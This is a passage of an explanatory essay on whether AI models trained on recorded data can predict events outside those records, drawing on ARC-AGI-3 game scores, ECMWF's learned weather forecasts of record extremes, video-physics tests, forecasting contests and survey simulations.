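In another experiment that bears directly on the passivity claim, the Qwen Team trained a model only to predict the results of recorded actions, without letting it take any. Afterwards the model was better at acting, with its score rising from 33.3% to 39.6% on command-line tasks and from 33.4 to 46.2 on search. One task required setting up a mail server that kept rejecting messages. The original model wrongly predicted that the server would look up the delivery route before checking the recipient, and it ran out of time changing the wrong settings. The trained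 model predicted the right order and fixed the problem.

### Experience instead of human records

The leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made the best-known case for learning by acting in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that models trained on human writing inherit its limits. For example, a system trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and going beyond Newton required experiments. They want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, rather than on a person's opinion of an answer.

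One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and produced around 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This supports their view that practice can take a system well beyond its records. But a proof checker immediately determines with certainty whether a proof is valid, and it uses very few resources. A heart rate responds slowly and for many reasons, so an agent that learned from it would face the confounding problem again unless it could run controlled experiments.

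LeCun's alternative relies more on watching than on doing. In June 2025, while he was still at Meta, the company released V-JEPA 2, which learned to predict abstract representations from more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to predict the effects of movements. Robot arms in two laboratories that were new to the model could then use it to pick up and place objects. It predicted the results of different movements and compared them with a picture of the goal. The tasks were simple, and the robots often failed at some of them. Nearly all the training was passive, and even the robot recordings showed movements controlled by people, so V-JEPA 2 is better evidence for the value of video than for the passivity claim.

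### From simulation to robots

In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy Lee argues against relying on practice in a simulator as a substitute for acting in the world. A chess program that practises against itself is playing the real game, but a program that flies a simulated rocket is solving a different and probably easier problem. To decide what the simulator can leave out, engineers need to know how rockets fail, so the simulator will be missing any failures that nobody has thought of.

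Lee accepts that simulation works for simpler mechanical tasks, such as an OpenAI robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. In 2019, OpenAI trained the hand's control network on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn. The real hand succeeded 60% of the time on moderately scrambled cubes and 20% on the hardest ones. In 2023, University of Zurich researchers had more success with a racing drone trained in simulation, which won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. But they had first corrected the simulator with measurements from real flights, as one would expect from Lee's argument. They needed little real data because the physics of a drone is already well understood.

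People are much harder to simulate. By 2021, Waymo had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, yet Lee reported that its cars still had trouble with police officers directing traffic. He also noted that its driverless service avoided freeways, but Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in November 2025. He doubted that anyone could simulate human behaviour well enough, because brains are too complicated and there is too little data about what people think.

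Developers now use language models for this purpose. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes simulated users as one of the field's two main branches. One project trained its simulator on 384,000 recorded conversations with the roles reversed, so that the model learned to write the person's side. The survey also finds that cheaper training data tend to be less realistic. Some of the cheapest data come from a single model playing the user, the agent and the environment. Practice of this kind can teach an agent to use information already in the model, but it can't show how a real user would act in ways that neither the agent nor the model would predict.

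### Games with no instructions

A good test of learning by acting should use rules that aren't in any record. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes such a test, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that people find easier than AI systems do. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and offers at most seven kinds of action. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, but people with no preparation solved every game.

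Scores depend on how many actions the player needs. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the human's number of actions divided by the AI's, then squared, up to a maximum of 1. A model that solves a level in 100 actions when a person needs 10 therefore gets 1%. The low scores at the start thus exaggerate how often models failed.

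| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 70% | 100% |

The standard ARC-AGI-3 setup discards a model's reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it writes for itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise older material. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from forgetting what it had found out.

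*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports that Astra, in the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It tracked each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, what the controls did and its planned moves. When it could also run code, it wrote programs that modelled the game, searched for solutions and compared its predictions with what happened. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a much smaller team, Tufa Labs, won the accompanying competition with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, the team's entry at an earlier stage used a small open model that played by writing and running Python.

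These results refute any version of the passivity claim that says systems built from language models can't learn by acting. They don't show that reading alone prepared the models to do this, because developers also train such models through practice with rewards. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that this later training matters. As of March 2026, models with only the first stage of training still did poorly on the Foundation's 2019 puzzles, while models trained to reason at length had nearly mastered them. However, those puzzles don't involve acting, so the difference may come from reasoning rather than experience of interaction.

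It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer can weaken this kind of test without seeing its questions. A model invents similar puzzles, solves them and checks the answers, and the developer trains it on the successful attempts, perhaps millions of times. The Foundation thinks this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the tests' usual colour code, although the prompt didn't name the test or explain the code.

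Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and it hasn't explained why the model improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training plausible and compares the result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved much less. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move. But it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

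OpenAI credits Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which leaves open how much it had practised on similar games. It can't simply have memorised the answers, because its near-perfect scores came from games that were not public. But every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can therefore learn what a button does by pressing it once, whereas a doctor can learn very little about a drug from one patient's recovery.

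## Tests against events that the records do not contain

If a model has learned only its records, it should fail on events that the records could not include. In a fair test of this, the outcome must be absent from the training data, because it happened after training ended or because nobody had measured it before. It must also be hard to guess from base rates, the frequencies of past outcomes. In a town where it rains on 5% of days, someone who forecasts dry weather every day will be right 95% of the time without knowing any meteorology.

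Forecasters therefore compare a model with some other forecast of the same events:

skill = 1 − (model's average error / other forecast's average error)

A skill of zero means the model did no better than the method it was compared with, and a skill of 0.2 means its error was 20% smaller. A model needs only a little information about the present situation to beat the average of past years, but much more to beat a good physical simulation.

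### How a model learns the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a physical model and a learned one. The physical model, the IFS, solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. It needs a complete starting point, but instruments measure the atmosphere only at scattered places and times. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. The result is called an analysis. A reanalysis applies one version of this procedure to several decades of observations.

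The learned model, the AIFS, takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts the state six hours later without solving the equations. It then uses that prediction as its next input. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), ECMWF trained the single-forecast version on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2018, and then on its own day-to-day analyses. Another version produces an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is. Since May 2026, each of its four daily runs has produced 51 forecasts of the next 15 days (ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*).

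The learned model now outperforms the physical model on most of the centre's own measures. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that its errors several days ahead were typically 5% to 15% smaller than the physical model's. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, which made them as accurate as physical forecasts made half a day to a day later. The second version also predicts ocean waves. Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its errors in wave height were about 10% smaller than the physical model's when they checked both against satellite measurements.

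Learned weather forecasts don't always outperform physics-based ones. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two at individual weather stations and found that the raw physical forecasts did better in all three regions it considered, at every lead time. After statistical correction, the learned forecasts did better in the tropics.

These results meet both conditions of a fair test. The weather occurred after the training data ended, and the comparison was with one of the best physical simulations in the world.

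### The physics in the training data

However, a physical model helped to make every analysis the learned model was trained on, by supplying the short forecast that fills the gaps between observations. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center makes this point in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The AIFS also still needs a fresh analysis to start each forecast. Its success is therefore weaker evidence against the omission claim than it first appears, because the physical model's equations had already filled in much of what the instruments missed.

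The learned model depends on how ECMWF's analyses describe the atmosphere. When ECMWF updated its physical system in 2026, the analyses began to describe the same atmosphere differently. Clare and colleagues report that starting the first version of the AIFS from the new analyses increased its errors in temperature near the ground by up to 20%. Retraining on several months of the new analyses removed the problem almost everywhere. A small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic, probably because the retraining data included little winter sea ice.

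ECMWF is also testing a model that learns from gridded observations alone, without reanalysis. It takes the latest 30 hours of measurements, builds an internal estimate of the atmosphere, and predicts what the instruments will measure next. By November 2026, a prototype was running in real time, using only some of the available instruments. ECMWF says earlier experiments produced skilful forecasts several days ahead. If this approach matches the AIFS, that result would be much better evidence that records are enough.

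### Weather beyond the record

Record-breaking weather is a harder test than ordinary weather, which resembles many days in the training data. The learned models performed poorly in the first large study of such records, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) defined a record as weather more extreme than anything in ERA5 for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each grid cell and time separately.

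Most of the learned models predicted temperature better across all weather than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The learned models underestimated record heat, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

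But even a forecaster that knew the exact probabilities could make larger errors the further the temperature exceeded the record. These models were trained to minimise squared error, which makes the best forecast the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is 38 °C. On days that break the record, the temperature will average about 41.1 °C, so the forecast will be 3.1 degrees too low on average. On days that break it by at least 2 degrees, the forecast will be 4.7 degrees too low on average.

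HRES doesn't have this handicap, because it simulates one possible course of the weather rather than averaging over many. Selecting events by their outcome can mislead, so Zhang and colleagues also selected events by what was forecast. HRES still did better, but this check doesn't make the two kinds of forecast comparable. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 and found that which model did better on temperature records depended on whose estimate of the true temperature they used. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors with every reference dataset.

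A better test is whether an ensemble gives records the right probability. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the physical ensemble for 2022, a year after all their training data. They measured errors with a score that counts only values beyond the old record, r:

score = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz, for z from r upwards

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, x is the temperature that occurred, and 1(x ≤ z) is 1 if x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. An ensemble scores poorly if it misses a record or predicts one that doesn't occur. The table gives the range of skill across the four learned ensembles, relative to the physical one.

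| | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |

The standard deviation measures how much a place's most extreme reading for that month varies from year to year. For wind, three of the four ensembles beat the physical one at the old record, but two of those three lost their advantage for more extreme winds at longer lead times.

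The impressive figures for extreme heat are less convincing than those for extreme cold. Only 28 readings went that far beyond the old heat record, and neighbouring readings may belong to the same heatwave. The physical ensemble predicted such heat more than eight times as often as it occurred, so most of the learned ensembles' advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 readings, one learned ensemble, Google's WeatherNext 2, had an error 18% larger than the physical ensemble's. For extreme cold, the learned ensembles did better than the physical ensemble on the events that happened.

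Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reached a similar conclusion using a different reference. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, which means a correctable bias caused much of the gap. WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities of a record than the corrected ensemble. Three days ahead, its skill relative to the uncorrected ensemble was 24%, compared with 14% for the corrected ensemble.

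So learned models can forecast record-breaking local weather, at least for temperature. But these models were trained on data from the whole globe, and a heatwave new to Belgium may look much like an old one in Spain. Zhang and colleagues mention that one learned model predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, perhaps because it resembled earlier storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* uses the term "gray swan" for weather that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the available records.

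Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study. They removed every strong tropical cyclone, categories 3 to 5, from the training data of an early weather model. The model then couldn't forecast category 5 storms and predicted weaker ones instead. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there with some skill, having trained on strong cyclones elsewhere.

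A better choice of records can also improve cyclone forecasts. Haiden and Chevallier found that the AIFS predicted the positions of cyclones better than the physical model but underestimated their strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a Google model trained on a database of past cyclones as well as on analyses. On average, its forecasts of the track, strength and size of storms from 2023 to 2025 were as good as those that leading operational models made at least a day later.

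### Balls, colours and filmed experiments

Video is another dense record of physical events. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI started a debate about whether video generators are genuine world models when it presented its generator, Sora, as a step towards simulating the world. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, tested the idea by training video generators on simple simulated videos of balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or flew in an arc. They then showed the generators the first few frames of a new video.

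At speeds within the range of the training videos, the predictions were very accurate, and they improved with larger models and more data. Outside that range, errors were roughly ten times as large, and neither larger models nor more data helped much. A ball rolling at constant speed moves the same distance at every step. This law is even simpler than the one for orbits, and a generator that had learned it would be right at any speed. The generators seemed instead to copy the most similar training video. After training on fast balls only, they made slow balls speed up. When the training data also contained mirror images of the videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction.

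The researchers also found that colour mattered most in determining similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. A generator trained only on red balls and blue squares would turn a blue ball into a blue square. This is stronger evidence for the shortcut claim than the orbit experiments, because fitting an ellipse still gives the right orbit, whereas no physical law turns a ball into a square. The generator did better with new combinations of familiar objects. As the number of combination templates in training rose from 6 to 60, the share of videos that broke physical laws fell from 67% to 10%.

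To test some generators trained on ordinary video, Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 physical events for a benchmark called Physics-IQ, published in January 2025. Because the footage was new, no generator could have trained on it. The researchers gave each generator the start of an event and had it generate the next five seconds. They filmed every event twice and set 100% as the similarity between the two real takes, because paint, for example, never spreads in exactly the same way. The best generator scored below 30%. Sora's videos were the hardest to tell from real ones but scored only about 10%, so a video could look realistic and still get the physics wrong. The generators all date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about the best ones of 2026.

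### Forecasting contests

Human affairs have no law like the one for the rolling ball. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI systems, or bots, with professional forecasters on questions about the coming months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast, and does the same for ten professionals.

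The head-to-head score is closely related to the log loss used to train language models. For a yes-or-no question it is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both are the probabilities given to what actually happened. Suppose the bots say 70% and the professionals 80%. If the event happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't, they gave 30% to the right outcome and the professionals gave 20%, so the bots score +41. One confident mistake can therefore cancel several small wins.

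| Contest | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave 22% more probability to what happened, and −0.26 means about 0.3% more. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, compared with nine of the ten in spring. Adding weaker bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

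AIs have also done well in other forecasting contests. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). On a separate benchmark, AI models have likely matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

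That benchmark shows how hard it is to meet the second condition of a fair test. On some questions the forecasters can see a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and copying that price is an easy way to do well. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the objection is reasonable. The Metaculus result is harder to explain by copying, because professionals also know the base rates and can look up prices.

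Bots also use information from outside their training data. The bot that won the spring contest ran several news and web searches for each question, then combined repeated forecasts. The outcomes it forecast were not yet in any record, but much of the evidence for them was in that week's news. The contests therefore test whether a model trained on old text can interpret new text, and the best bots now do so about as well as professionals. Without access to the news, a model would lack information about current conditions, as a weather model would without today's observations.

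### Predicting experiments and particular people

Unpublished experiments are a cleaner test because no one can look up their results. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment, some people see a message, and their opinions are compared with those of people who didn't see it. The researchers had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different Americans, with and without the message.

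GPT-4's predictions of 476 experimental effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results. For studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, the correlation was 0.90, so it can't have memorized those answers. People asked to forecast the same results did no better. GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't reveal. The result counts against a broad version of the passivity claim, because GPT-4 predicted what interventions would do without carrying any out. However, the interventions were mostly short texts, and people have written a great deal about what persuades people.

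Predicting individuals is harder. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as each person. Because people's answers to such surveys vary, the researchers had the participants take it twice, two weeks apart. The model matched their first answers 85% as well as their own second answers did. But when given only facts such as a person's age, sex, race and politics, it still reached 71%, so most of the accuracy came from how people of that kind usually answer.

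A model can also match a high percentage of answers without telling people apart. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a model that predicts yes for everyone will be right 80% of the time. Olivier Toubia and colleagues measured how well simulations distinguish individuals in 19 studies in 2025, using simulated versions of real people based on their answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The correlation between a person's answers and those of the simulated version averaged only about 0.2. The simulated people also differed from one another less than the real ones did. A model can easily produce this flattening by giving everyone the most likely answer, which makes the simulated population unanimous even on a question that splits real people 60 to 40.

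### Which records support prediction

Weather records have nearly every advantage for machine learning. They cover the whole atmosphere every few hours for more than 40 years, they include most of what determines the next few days, and the laws of physics don't change after training ends. But dense records and stable laws aren't enough to make a model work on events outside its records. Kang's videos recorded every movement of the balls without error, under laws that never changed, and the generators still failed at unfamiliar speeds.

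Those videos lacked coverage. The generators handled new combinations after training on enough variety, just as Sun's weather model handled strong cyclones in one ocean after training on them in another. Both successes depended on training data that contained the parts of the new situation. Neither experiment found a model that could handle situations unlike anything in its records, as a physical law can. The learned ensembles' success with record heat doesn't contradict this, since many local heat records fall within the range of weather the planet has already had.

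Better observations help, but a model also learns how they were processed, so a change in ECMWF's analyses could make the model's forecasts worse even if the atmosphere hadn't changed. Ordinary video is plentiful, but a camera doesn't record the mass of a box or the friction under it, and people seldom film the dull cases that would reveal them.

By these standards, forecasts of human affairs should be the worst, because the records are patchy, the people who write them have their own interests, and what was true of one election may not hold at the next. Bots still do well, partly because fresh news makes up for old training data and partly because their competitors face the same difficulties. A bot can tie with professional forecasters while both are wrong about many things, whereas a video generator has to match what the camera recorded. Predictions about the average person also succeed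 more often than predictions about a particular one, because thousands of writers have left evidence about the average, while most individuals have left little about themselves.
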